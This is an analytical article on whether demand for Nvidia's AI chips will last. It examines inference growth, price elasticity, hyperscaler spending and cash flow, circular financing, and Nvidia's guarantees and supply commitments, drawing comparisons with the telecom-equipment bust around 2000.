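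Agents multiply the work again. An agent takes a step, such as running a program, reads the result and chooses the next step, often for hours. At each step it needs the record of everything that has happened so far. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the record is 100,000 tokens long after 100 steps, but an agent that rereads it from the beginning at every step will have processed about 5 million. Doubling the number of steps would roughly quadruple that total.

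Developers store the results of processing text that a model has already read, then reuse them. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) explains that sellers charge far less for these stored tokens because the chips don't have to repeat the calculation. Token counts that include them therefore overstate how much computing agents need.

Token counts have grown. OpenRouter is a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) found in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* that its volume rose from 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, almost 14,000 times as many. By 2026, coding and general-purpose agents dominated its largest applications. Kress told analysts in November 2026 that OpenRouter's weekly volume was 35 times its level a year earlier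 and 3.5 times its level three months earlier, as 王 and 谭 (2026) report in *直击英伟达财报电话会，Token降价、旧芯片涨租*.

Kress had good reason to choose a flattering example, and OpenRouter's customers are unusually quick to try new models. But Zhang and colleagues found that OpenRouter's token volume had grown no faster than the totals Google reports for all its products. OpenRouter's revenue, however, had grown faster than that of the largest developers, so its data is a better guide to how much AI models are used than to how much money they bring in.

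Suppliers' statements suggest that computing capacity was scarce throughout this period. In November 2025, Nvidia told investors that cloud providers had sold out and that customers were fully using even their A100-generation chips, according to VectorShift's summary of the call. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. That November, Kress said that customers were renewing leases on H100-generation chips at up to twice the old price, and that rents for the newer B300 had risen more than 60% since its launch. However, training uses the same chips, so the shortage alone doesn't prove that inference caused it.

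### The DeepSeek scare

Efficiency gains are the main reason to doubt that more inference will mean more chip sales. If each answer takes half as much computing, existing chips can produce twice as many answers.

This worry drove down Nvidia's shares in January 2025, after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best. DeepSeek had estimated that training V3, the model underlying R1, cost about $5.6 million, while American developers were spending billions. It also charged roughly a tenth of its rivals' prices for both models. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, from $142.62 to $118.42, according to *Nvidia Just Had Its Worst 5 Days Since 2022* (Ehsan, 2026). The fall wiped out nearly $600 billion of market value, more than any company had ever lost in a day.

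DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure covered only the chip time for training V3 itself, at an assumed rental price, and DeepSeek stated that it excluded earlier research and experiments. If final training runs took the same share of research and development computing at DeepSeek as at OpenAI in 2024, a little under a tenth, that computing cost DeepSeek nearly $60 million in total. That was still remarkably cheap, but comparing $5.6 million with an American developer's whole budget exaggerated the difference. DeepSeek also trained V3 on Nvidia's chips.

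Nvidia's sales kept rising after the scare. In the first full quarter that followed, to April 2025, data centre revenue was $39 billion, up 73% from a year earlier. *How Nvidia's next-gen GPUs are fueling an inference supercycle* (Chen, 2025) attributes this partly to a shift towards inference. A year after the scare, Nvidia's total quarterly revenue had reached $68.1 billion, also up 73% from a year earlier. Ehsan writes that the shares recovered once buyers decided that cheaper AI would increase demand for chips. Even at their low point in November 2026, the shares closed 18% above their price before the scare.

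This shows that a big gain in efficiency, such as DeepSeek's, need not reduce Nvidia's sales. Agents and reasoning models were taking off at the same time, so we can't tell whether the gain increased sales. Nvidia might have sold even more without DeepSeek's methods.

### When cheaper computing raises spending

The buyers' reasoning goes back to the English economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal, because cheaper steam power had so many new uses. Whether the same happens with AI depends on how strongly use responds to price, which economists call the price elasticity of demand.

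Suppose customers buy 100 units of computing at $1 each, and the price halves. If use triples, they buy 300 units for $150, so spending rises by 50%. If use grows only by half, they buy 150 units for $75, and spending falls by 25%. Use has to double for spending to stay the same. In general, a price cut raises spending if the price elasticity of demand is above one and lowers it if it is below one.

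Economists have few measurements of price elasticity for AI, and none covers the whole market. The last column below applies each elasticity to a 50% price cut.

| What the researchers studied | Elasticity | Change in spending |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's cloud computing, 2013 | 1.2 | Up 15% |
| One provider's sales of one AI model | Just above 1 | Almost none |
| One version of an AI model | About 0.7 | Down 19% |
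| Cloud computing, a more recent study | About 0.5 | Down 29% |

The two cloud figures that *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) cites are for renting general-purpose computers, so the estimate for a single provider is more relevant. Several companies often sell access to the same model, and Demirer and colleagues looked at how each company's sales changed as prices changed from day to day. A company that cuts its price can take customers from others selling the same thing, so its sales should respond far more than total use does. Since even those sales responded only slightly more than one for one, the elasticity of the whole market is probably below one in the short run. Demirer and colleagues conclude that Jevons's effect is unlikely over that period, though they call the estimate preliminary.

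The elasticity estimate of 0.7 is probably too low. Zhang and colleagues got it mostly by comparing expensive models with cheap ones, and expensive models may have advantages that tests don't capture. The estimate is also hard to reconcile with how companies set prices. If it were right, a seller that raised its price would take in more money while doing less work, so it would keep raising the price until customers became more sensitive.

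OpenAI's price cuts in 2026 show how easily switching can look like new demand. Three weeks after launching its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI cut the price of two of them because it could run them more efficiently (Axios, *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices*, 2026). It cut the price of Terra by 20% and the smaller Luna by 80%, and had used a third GPT-5.6 model, Sol, to find some of the savings (Willison, 2026). After an 80% cut, use of Luna has to grow fivefold to bring in the same revenue.

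During a temporary discount on OpenRouter, daily use of OpenAI's Terra rose 5.6-fold and use of Luna 13.8-fold, while use of Sol, which stayed at full price, rose only 10%. But according to *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, most of the market share OpenAI gained came from other developers. When customers switch developers, work moves from one company's chips to another's, so Nvidia may not sell any more chips.

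### Better models or cheaper ones

Elasticities that low seem to conflict with the rapid growth in use. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of ability falls by 71% a year. At an elasticity of 0.7, that would multiply use by only about 2.4 a year and reduce spending by nearly a third. Yet OpenRouter's revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical leading model's first year on the market.

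Most of that growth must have had other causes, such as new customers and better models. The price of a given level of ability fell mainly because developers released better models, while the prices of existing models hardly changed. Customers moved to the better models and gained more in better answers than in savings, so the average price they paid per token fell by only 17% a year.

This is good news for Nvidia as long as models keep improving. An agent that can newly finish a day's programming creates demand that no discount on last year's model could. But it also means that inference can't fully replace training, because training produces the better models. If progress stopped, inference could still grow as more people adopted existing models and found uses for cheaper answers. That growth would depend much more on price, though, and the measured price elasticities are discouraging.

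Customers might also choose cheaper models over the best ones. Tunguz, an investor, estimates in *There's not enough AI* that the cheapest good models offer 84% of the ability of the best for 1% to 5% of the cost. Tunguz expects them to attract work that was too expensive for the top models, so that total hours of GPU use keep growing. That growth depends on the cheap models mostly taking on new jobs. If customers moved existing work to them, that work would need much less computing, though the price gap exaggerates the saving in computing because developers charge a premium for their best models.

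### How much more use would be enough?

Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing power of its AI chips grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore handle about 77% more agent work than a year before. If that gain continued alongside the 49% yearly gain in computing power per dollar, customers who kept their spending on chips flat would eventually need agent work to grow about 2.6-fold each year to keep those chips in use.

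The 77% gain covers only one year and may not last, so this is a rough guide. OpenRouter's 35-fold growth in tokens is far above it, even allowing for stored tokens and small models. But growth that fast can't last long, because it would soon require a very large amount of work. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimated that chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once using the most advanced models. The upper figure is about the size of the American workforce. With efficient open models, the same chips could run billions of agents.

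### Moving inference to other chips

Even if inference grows fast enough, Nvidia may not supply the chips for it. A finished model is easier to move to other hardware, such as Google's and Amazon's custom chips, than a training run is, because training requires thousands of chips to work together and researchers keep changing the software.

Nvidia has begun to use different chips for different parts of inference. A model first processes the whole request, which takes a lot of calculation, and then generates its answer token by token, which depends more on how quickly the chip can fetch data from memory. According to TrendForce (2026), Nvidia's newest system uses Vera Rubin racks for the first step and separate racks of chips designed by Groq and made by Samsung for the second. The split should make answers faster, but hardware built only to generate tokens is of little use for training, so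 its owners would lose some of the flexibility that Nvidia advertises.

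## Do the buyers earn enough from AI to keep buying?

The big cloud companies appear to earn a good return on the AI computing they already rent out. But some of their largest customers are model developers that pay partly with investors' money. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta all spent more cash than their businesses brought in. The buyers can probably keep buying at the 2026 rate for some time, but to keep raising their spending, they need much more AI revenue or a lot of borrowed money.

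### Who pays Nvidia

Hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data centre products in the quarter to October 2026. That was 56% of Nvidia's data centre sales, down from 68% in the quarter to January, according to its quarterly figures. Most of the fall came in the quarter to April, when sales to hyperscalers grew by 2% from the previous quarter while sales to all other data centre customers grew by 60%, from $20.1 billion to $32.2 billion.

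Nvidia still depends on the hyperscalers more than the split suggests. Nvidia said in its report for the quarter to July 2026 that sales to those other customers grew partly because of "hyperscalers utilizing AI clouds". Microsoft, for example, rents computing power from CoreWeave and Nebius. Nvidia counts the chips those companies buy as AI cloud sales, but a cut in Microsoft's budget would reduce those sales too.

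American companies have to disclose any customer that accounts for 10% or more of revenue, though they needn't name it. Three direct customers accounted for 16%, 15% and 13% of Nvidia's revenue in the first half of the year, or 44% between them. Concentration seems to have fallen if you look only at the July quarter, when one direct customer reached the threshold, at 16%. Two did a year earlier, at 23% and 16%.

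Those figures imply large swings in purchases from one quarter to the next. Two of the three customers fell below 10% of Nvidia's revenue in the July quarter, so each bought less than $9.6 billion. To reach their half-year totals, one must have bought at least $16 billion in the April quarter and the other at least $12 billion. Nvidia's revenue still grew by 18% between the two quarters.

The swings are weak evidence about demand for AI, because a direct customer is often a server maker buying for somebody else. Taiwanese manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta build servers with Nvidia's chips and sell them to cloud companies. If a hyperscaler moves an order from one manufacturer to another, both manufacturers' percentages change even though the hyperscaler wants the same number of chips. Nvidia estimated in its *Segment Information* for fiscal 2026 that 76% of data centre revenue from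 customers based in Taiwan was really for buyers in the United States and Europe.

Nvidia discloses much less about the buyers at the end of the chain. It says that some indirect customers each account for 10% or more of its revenue, but doesn't say how many there are or what share each contributes. It also estimates that one "AI research and deployment company", a phrase OpenAI uses to describe itself, contributed a meaningful amount of revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. If OpenAI spent less on cloud services, a cloud company could buy fewer servers, and the server maker could then order less from Nvidia.

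### What the four largest buyers are spending

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend $720–740 billion on capital expenditure in 2026, nearly three times what they spent two years earlier, as Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, reports. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, tracks how their plans grew during the year:

| Company | 2026 plan in January | 2026 plan in October |
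|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |

Nvidia gets only part of this. The totals include buildings and custom chips, and Amazon's also covers robots and satellites.

For 2027, Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase, but neither has given a figure. Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely.

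The buyers' spending plans now exceed the cash available to pay for them. Operating cash flow is the cash a company's business brings in before capital expenditure, and free cash flow is what remains afterwards. In the 12 months to September 2026, Amazon had operating cash flow of $168.3 billion and free cash flow of minus $42.4 billion, according to Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026). Its capital expenditure was therefore about 125% of its operating cash flow, up from 89% a year earlier.

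Alphabet's capital expenditure was about 120% of its operating cash flow in the third quarter, though a European fine and a build-up of TPU systems for sale made that quarter look worse than usual. Meta's free cash flow was negative too. Over 12 months, the four companies together still had $62 billion left after capital expenditure, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Fitzgerald's totals imply that they spent roughly nine-tenths of their operating cash flow on capital expenditure.

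This weakens an argument that reassured investors in 2025. That August, Dave Novosel, an analyst at the research firm Gimme Credit, told Fortune that Nvidia's reliance on so few customers was a significant risk, but that those customers had plenty of cash and "massive amounts of free cash flow". They are still very profitable, and lenders will probably keep trusting them, but their spare cash has shrunk by 70% in a year.

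Nobody can say exactly how much of the spending comes from debt, because companies don't match their loans to particular purchases. When free cash flow is negative, a company has to borrow, sell assets or use its savings. Amazon had to find at least $42 billion in these ways, a fifth of its capital expenditure.

Some of the borrowing may not appear as debt in the hyperscalers' accounts. Fitzgerald describes data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that will cost $41 billion, and Meta has committed to invest only 20% of that. Other investors and their lenders must supply the remaining $33 billion or so, and Meta will start paying rent in 2028 and 2029.

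If the four companies' spending reaches $1 trillion in 2027, they will have to borrow more. Their operating cash flow is now about $700 billion a year. Even if all four matched the 29% growth Amazon just reported, they would have about $900 billion, which would leave them $100 billion short before they paid any dividends.

Alphabet would find it hard to stop buying suddenly. At the end of September it had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, more than four times its planned capital expenditure for 2026. It had another $152 billion in leases that had not yet begun and other obligations. The purchase commitments cover energy and Alphabet's own chips as well as equipment from other companies, so they don't guarantee orders for Nvidia.

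Smaller buyers have a harder time raising money. Nvidia believes that AI clouds and model developers want much more computing than they can finance, because they lack the credit ratings to borrow cheaply and sign long leases.

### How much a data centre has to earn

Suppose a company invests $100 billion, with $60 billion going on chips that last five years and $40 billion on buildings that last fifteen. To recover the money over those periods, it needs $12 billion a year for the chips and $2.7 billion for the buildings. That would leave its investors with no return. The yearly sum that also pays a return is:

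yearly earnings = cost × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here r is the yearly return and n is the number of years the asset lasts. For a 10% return, the chips have to earn $15.8 billion a year. In the first year, $6 billion of this is the return on $60 billion, and the other $9.8 billion repays part of the cost. That leaves $50.2 billion to recover, so the next year's return is only $5 billion and more of the earnings go towards the cost. After five years the company has recovered the full cost.

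| | Chips last five years | Chips last three years |
|---|---|---|
| Chips ($60 billion) | $15.8 billion a year | $24.1 billion a year |
| Buildings ($40 billion) | $5.3 billion a year | $5.3 billion a year |
| Total | $21.1 billion a year | $29.4 billion a year |

The company must have these sums left after paying for electricity, staff and repairs. With three-year chips, the same data centre has to earn 39% more than in the other column, which is why the dispute over useful life matters so much to buyers.

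The example is close to what hyperscalers buy. Alphabet spent about 65% of its technical investment in the third quarter on servers and networking, which it expects to use for six years, and 35% on data centres. With that mix and those chip lives, a $100 billion investment would have to earn $19.5 billion a year.

The four companies' planned spending for 2026 would have to earn about $154 billion a year at the five-year rate, or about $215 billion at the three-year rate. Another $1 trillion in 2027 would add $211 billion a year at the five-year rate. The true amounts are somewhat smaller because some of the spending, such as that on Amazon's warehouses, is unrelated to AI.

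### What AI brings in

Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), is the best test because Amazon reports AWS's revenue, profit and investment separately. Amazon (2026) reported that AWS revenue grew 39.3% in the third quarter, its fastest growth in nearly five years. That brought revenue to an annual rate of $184 billion, about $52 billion more than a year earlier. Quarterly operating income rose from $11.4 billion to $17.8 billion, an increase of about $26 billion a year.

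A year earlier, by Fitzgerald's figures, AWS was investing about $100 billion a year. By the calculation above, that investment has to earn about $21 billion a year, about $15 billion to cover depreciation and $6 billion in profit. AWS's operating income, which is already net of depreciation, has grown by about four times that $6 billion.

This result somewhat overstates how profitable AI is, because AWS's older business of storing data and running ordinary software was growing anyway, and equipment that AWS has bought but not yet switched on doesn't reduce its profits. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that renting out AI computing loses money. Profits will soon be harder to sustain, because AWS had doubled its investment to $51.1 billion a quarter. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, which would take its revenue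 to about $360 billion a year.

The model developers that rent much of this computing started with far less revenue. OpenAI's revenue was running at just over $20 billion a year at the end of 2025. It planned to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. To cover computing alone, its revenue that year would have had to average about two and a half times the year-end rate, and investors have to supply any shortfall.

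Anthropic looked stronger. Its revenue was running at about $9 billion a year at the end of 2025, and in April 2026 it announced that the rate had passed $30 billion. That is $7.5 billion a quarter, more than the roughly $6 billion it expected to spend on computing that quarter. Such rates extrapolate from a short period's sales, so they can overstate or understate a year's revenue. But they show that AI revenue can grow as fast as spending on chips, at least for one successful developer.

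Meta has no cloud business on the scale of Amazon's, so it has to recover most of its investment through advertising and its own AI products. Its managers told investors in October that Muse, its AI model, was "very compute-intensive to run". They expect to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, and think this will make it profitable once its sales are large enough. Advertising may already be recovering some of the investment, since AI helps Meta choose what to show people, but outsiders can't separate that revenue from what Meta would have earned anyway.

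### Forecasts of a shortfall

David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia published the best-known warning, *AI's $200B Question*, in September 2023. Nvidia was then selling about $50 billion of data centre chips a year. Cahn doubled this to include the buildings, electricity and other costs of a data centre, and doubled it again so that the companies using the chips could keep a gross margin of 50%. Each year's purchases therefore had to bring in $200 billion over their lives, and even with generous guesses about AI revenue, he found a shortfall of $125 billion. He repeated the calculation in June 2024, when Nvidia's sales were heading for $150 billion a year. The required revenue had risen to $600 billion and the gap to $500 billion.

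Cahn's warning failed as a guide to Nvidia's sales. In the quarter to October 2026 alone, Nvidia's data centre business sold more than twice the yearly amount Cahn started from. Part of the reason is that Cahn compared what chips must earn over their whole lives with what AI companies earn in one year. If the chips bought in 2023 last five years, they need to bring in about $40 billion a year. The yearly requirement reaches $200 billion only after buyers have made the same purchase every year for five years.

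It is still unclear whether buyers earn enough from AI, because they have since bought again on a much larger scale. At the October 2026 pace of $430 billion a year, Cahn's method gives $1.7 trillion in required annual revenue. That is probably too high, since Nvidia now sells complete racks and networking as well as chips, so the rest of the data centre adds less to the cost. If equipment makes up 65% of the total, as at Alphabet, the figure is about $1.3 trillion before electricity. AWS's total revenue, including non-AI services, is about a seventh of that.

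In November 2025, analysts at JPMorgan estimated that the AI industry would need about $650 billion in revenue a year, indefinitely, to earn a 10% return on the investment they expected through 2030. They equated this to about $35 a month from every iPhone user or $180 a month from every Netflix subscriber.

It is too early to judge that forecast, but spending is running ahead. If just four companies invest what they plan for 2026 and Fitzgerald's $1 trillion for 2027, those two years of investment would need to earn about $365 billion a year before running costs. If spending keeps growing after that, the industry will need JPMorgan's $650 billion well before 2030.

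Consumers are unlikely to pay most of it. Employers could, by spending $540 a month on AI for each of 100 million workers. For an engineer or lawyer on a high salary, that would be a small expense if AI saved even a few hours a month. It is less obviously worthwhile for most other jobs.

### Short of capacity, or paying each other?

The hyperscalers answer sceptics by saying they can't build fast enough. Jassy told investors in October 2026 that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, or more than two million a year, and that customers were "gobbling it up" almost as quickly. D'Innocenzio (2026) reports in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* that the shares still fell 7% after the results, partly because investors worried about how much cash Amazon was using. Microsoft lowered its 2026 plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering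 capacity, which suggests a shortage of data centres rather than customers.

Customers have also signed contracts for years ahead. AWS had $578 billion in unfilled orders, more than twice as much as a year earlier, according to Wallstreetcn's account of the earnings call. That is over three years of AWS revenue at the current rate.

Sceptics point to the customers who signed the contracts. OpenAI alone agreed in November 2025 to spend $38 billion with AWS over seven years, and it can meet such commitments only if its revenue keeps growing or investors keep funding it. Amazon is also a large investor in Anthropic, one of its cloud customers, and gains on that investment added $9.5 billion to Amazon's pre-tax profit in the third quarter of 2025.

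Suppose users pay a model developer $10 billion, and the developer pays a cloud company $15 billion for computing. The developer raises the missing $5 billion by selling shares to the same cloud company. The two companies together report $25 billion of revenue, though only $10 billion came from outside. The cloud company appears to have a growing customer, but it has funded a third of that customer's bill itself. Nvidia also invests in companies that buy its chips, so some of the money it invests can return to it as revenue.

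A shortage of computing doesn't show that buyers earn enough from AI, because a developer spending investors' money uses just as many chips as one spending its customers' money. Spending by companies outside the AI industry is more useful evidence. Amazon reported that Fortune 500 companies' spending on Bedrock, its service for using AI models, had grown nearly sevenfold in a year. Most of those companies sell things other than AI, so their spending brings new money into the industry. But Amazon described Bedrock only as a multibillion-dollar business, and several billion dollars is small compared with $220 billion of capital expenditure.

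So the circular payments probably exaggerate the industry's revenue without accounting for most of its growth. They matter more in a downturn. If investors lost confidence, the developer in the example would have to cut its computing bill from $15 billion to $10 billion, even if its users kept paying as much as before.

### Are customers getting more productive?

Companies outside the industry will keep raising their AI budgets only if AI saves them money or helps them produce more. Overall economic growth is a poor guide to whether it does.

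Building data centres adds to a country's output even if nobody finds a good use for them. The resulting growth would disappear if construction stopped, so it can't be evidence that the data centres are worth building.

Figures for output per worker could miss the benefits of AI too. JPMorgan's $650 billion would be about 0.6% of world output, and customers were paying the industry much less than that in 2026. If customers gained only slightly more than they paid, economists would struggle to detect the gain in national statistics, because ordinary changes in the economy move those statistics by as much from year to year. Companies also took many years to reorganise their work around electric motors and computers before output per worker rose noticeably.

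The longer heavy spending continues, the harder it becomes to explain missing gains that way. An industry that charges its customers $650 billion a year has to give them benefits worth more than that, and gains that large should be visible. If they still aren't visible by the end of the decade, many customers will probably have started cutting their AI budgets.

### Electricity and local opposition

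Even buyers who can afford the chips may have nowhere to put them. Nvidia warns investors that a shortage of land, electricity or finished buildings could reduce its revenue, and that customers may delay buying its newest systems for lack of space. Large new sites take years to complete because they need permits, a grid connection and construction crews.

Delay is expensive for a buyer that already owns the chips. If the $60 billion of five-year chips in the earlier example sit idle for a year without power while newer models come out, they have four years left to earn back their cost and the return lost during the delay. To give investors 10%, they would have to earn $20.8 billion a year instead of $15.8 billion. Buyers who expect such delays have good reason to order later, once the building is nearly ready.

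Nvidia also lists community opposition among the things that could stop its customers' projects. People who live near proposed data centres object to higher electricity bills, noise and water use. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks these disputes, counted $98 billion of American projects that local opposition had blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025. Delayed projects may still go ahead, and a company refused in one county can often build in another, so the demand lost was much less than $98 billion.

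Slow construction could even make Nvidia's sales steadier. If a lack of power limits growth in the installed base to 30% a year when buyers wanted 60%, they buy fewer chips now but still have projects waiting when enthusiasm fades. Growth then has less far to fall, so the acceleration effect reduces sales by less. This helps only if buyers still want the computing capacity when the power arrives. Giving up a place in the queue for a grid connection costs a company that has lost confidence in AI far less than abandoning a finished data centre.

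## Does Nvidia finance its customers, and what would it owe if they stopped buying?

Many AI clouds and model developers want more computing than they can pay for. Nvidia helps some of them by buying their shares, renting computing they can't sell and guaranteeing their rent. In late October 2026 its customer guarantees came to as much as $118 billion. It had also promised its suppliers $390 billion for future parts and capacity. These supply commitments are the bigger danger. Suppliers would expect payment even if customers stopped ordering now, while most of the guarantees take effect only as new data centres open, from about 2028.

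### How Lucent, Nortel and Cisco lost money

In the late 1990s, dozens of new phone and internet companies were building networks, mostly with borrowed money. Lucent and Nortel, two of the largest makers of telecom equipment, lent to some of them. Suppose a supplier lends a phone company $100 million, and the company spends it on the supplier's switches. The supplier reports $100 million of sales straight away. If the borrower can't repay, it reports the loss a year or two later.

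By September 2000, Lucent had agreed to lend or guarantee about $8.1 billion for its customers. The new companies among them had counted on raising more money before their loans fell due, but investors were losing interest. One of them, Winstar, had a credit line of up to $2 billion from Lucent and filed for bankruptcy in April 2001 after Lucent refused it another advance. The equipment was poor security for the loans because other failed companies were selling the same kinds of switches. Lucent set aside about $3.5 billion for bad debts and customer loans over two years. Nortel had promised its customers about $3 billion in financing and had the same trouble.

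Lost sales hurt Lucent and Nortel even more than bad loans did. Lucent's sales, counting only the businesses it kept, fell by more than half in two years, and Nortel's fell from about $30 billion in 2000 to under $18 billion in 2001. Established phone companies that had never needed a supplier's loan were cutting their budgets too, so both suppliers would have suffered badly even if they had lent nothing.

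Cisco's largest loss came from parts it had committed to buy from suppliers well in advance. It made those commitments because parts were scarce and its sales had grown by more than half in its last full year before the crash. In early 2001, its sales fell by 30% in a single quarter. Cisco wrote off about $2.25 billion of inventory, much of it parts made for its own designs that other companies couldn't use.

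### How Nvidia's money comes back as sales

In September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI announced a plan for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI put 10 gigawatts of Nvidia's systems into service. OpenAI could use each instalment to help pay for the next batch of computing, and much of the money would return to Nvidia as sales. But the plan was only a letter of intent, and the companies did not complete it. In February 2026 Nvidia instead agreed to buy $30 billion of OpenAI shares as part of a larger funding round.

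The biggest arrangement between them is now a guarantee, which Nvidia gave in August 2026 for a data centre campus in Pike County, Ohio. From the terms in Nvidia's report for the quarter to July, it works like this:

1. SB Energy, a developer backed by the Japanese investor SoftBank, builds nine data centres with 4.25 gigawatts of power for computers.
2. OpenAI leases them for 20 years, but its credit rating isn't yet good enough to reassure the people financing the site.
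3. Nvidia promises to pay part of the rent and electricity bill if OpenAI defaults.
4. In return, the site will contain only Nvidia's AI systems, with a few exceptions.
5. Nvidia earns money on the systems. If OpenAI always pays its rent, the guarantee costs Nvidia nothing.

In August 2025 Huang estimated that Nvidia earned about $35 billion in sales from each gigawatt of new data centre. At that rate, filling the Ohio site once would bring in roughly $150 billion in sales. At a 75% gross margin, Nvidia's gross profit would be about $110 billion, slightly more than the most it could owe under the guarantee.

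Nvidia can be an AI cloud company's supplier, shareholder and customer at once. CoreWeave buys Nvidia's chips, borrows against them and rents them to developers such as OpenAI. In September 2025, Nvidia agreed that until April 2032 it would rent any computing capacity CoreWeave could not sell, under an order initially worth $6.3 billion. It bought another $2 billion of CoreWeave's shares in January 2026.

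Nvidia has since made similar promises to other AI clouds. Under agreements that typically last six years, the cloud company buys Nvidia's equipment and Nvidia commits to renting the capacity. If another customer offers more, the cloud company can take the capacity back and sell it to them, and Nvidia may get a share of the revenue. Nvidia is left renting the capacity that nobody else will pay more for. These commitments totalled $36 billion in July 2026.

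Nvidia also held $99 billion of shares in other companies by then and had committed to buying another $25 billion. It spent $42.4 billion on shares in the six months to July, compared with $1.2 billion in the same months of 2025. If all of that $42.4 billion had come back as orders, it would have paid for about a quarter of Nvidia's data centre sales in that half-year. The actual proportion must be lower, because some of the companies aren't customers and the rest also have to pay staff, landlords and other suppliers.

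These investments have also raised Nvidia's profits. Gains on shares, mostly ones it had not sold, contributed $23.7 billion in the half-year, a sixth of its profit before tax. A slump in AI would turn some of those gains into losses just as chip sales were falling.

### What a failed investment costs

High margins make this kind of financing look cheap. Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in a developer that spends it all on Nvidia's chips, which cost $2.5 billion to make. If the developer fails and its shares become worthless, Nvidia has already recovered its $10 billion through the sale and has lost only the $2.5 billion it spent making the chips.

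That reasoning works only if no other customer wanted the chips. If another buyer would have paid for them with its own money, Nvidia could have made the same $10 billion sale without investing, so the failed investment cost it the full $10 billion. Nvidia therefore has good reason to choose carefully whom it backs during a shortage. It has much less reason to do so when chips are plentiful, which is also when a sale is most likely to depend on credit.

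### When would the guarantees cost money?

Nvidia's AI financing guarantees rose from $108.5 billion to $118 billion in the quarter to October 2026. The $118 billion is the most Nvidia could have to pay, and it would pay only if a partner defaulted and other conditions applied, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026) reports that Nvidia had paid nothing by that date.

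The Ohio campus accounts for up to $105 billion. That leaves about $13 billion for everything else, up from $3.5 billion in July. The July figure covered data centre leases for selected AI cloud providers, which had put $712 million into escrow to partly protect Nvidia.

The amount Nvidia would owe depends heavily on when OpenAI defaults. Each Ohio guarantee generally starts when its lease does, and Nvidia expects the first of the nine phases to be ready in its fiscal 2029, which begins in early 2028. If OpenAI failed in 2027, Nvidia would probably owe little or nothing on the site, though it would lose a large customer. If OpenAI failed soon after all nine buildings opened, Nvidia's exposure would be near its peak. The exposure then shrinks as OpenAI pays rent, and the guarantees end early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating.

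Spread evenly over 20 years, $105 billion would be about $5 billion a year, less than Nvidia earned in a typical month of 2026. The landlord might also find another tenant, since a site with that much power is hard to find. But OpenAI is most likely to default when demand for AI computing is weak everywhere, and tenants would be scarce then.

Nvidia has also signed leases worth about $20 billion, each lasting around 15 years, for data centres that it plans to pass on to other companies. If it can't find anyone to take them over, it will have to pay the rent itself, even if no customer defaults.

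### The promises to suppliers

Nvidia's supply commitments have grown far faster than its sales:

| Quarter ending | Supply commitments | Revenue in the quarter | Commitments as a multiple of quarterly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $50.3 billion | $57.0 billion | 0.9 |
| April 2026 | $119 billion | $81.6 billion | 1.5 |
| July 2026 | $279 billion | $96.2 billion | 2.9 |
| October 2026 | $390 billion | $115.8 billion | 3.4 |

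The October 2025 figure comes from Boardroom Alpha's copy of Nvidia's accounts, and the October 2026 figure from secwatch.observer. In a year, Nvidia's quarterly revenue doubled and its supply commitments rose almost eightfold.

Nearly all of July's $279 billion total falls due by January 2029. Nvidia's *Q2FY27 CFO Commentary* lists $92 billion for the six months to January 2027, $87 billion for the following year, $88 billion for the year after that and $12 billion for later years. Nvidia was mainly reserving memory and manufacturing facilities for current and unreleased chips.

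Whether $390 billion is too much depends on how fast Nvidia grows. The goods it sold in the October 2026 quarter cost it about $29 billion, or $117 billion a year, so at that pace the commitments would cover more than three years of production. Nvidia expects rapid growth, however. If it meets the forecast of 75% growth that Wheatley reported, and its gross margin stays at the 71–72% it expects for the January quarter, its goods will cost about $210 billion in the year to January 2028. The commitments would then cover less than two years. If sales levelled off instead, Nvidia could have far more parts than it needs, even in a durable market.

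Customers have made far fewer long-term promises to Nvidia than Nvidia has made to its suppliers. In July 2026, it held only $2.8 billion in advance payments from customers and had $3.2 billion of revenue still to come from contracts lasting more than a year. The $3.2 billion excludes shorter contracts, so customers had certainly ordered much more. But Nvidia has promised to pay suppliers into 2029 based on demand that is mostly forecast.

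### How much could Nvidia cancel or resell?

Nobody outside Nvidia can say how much of the $390 billion it could avoid paying. Nvidia says some agreements "may be cancelable, rescheduled, or adjustable" before it places firm orders, but doesn't say how much they are worth. It adds that changes may cost extra, and elsewhere warns investors that it may be unable to reduce its commitments if demand is lower than expected.

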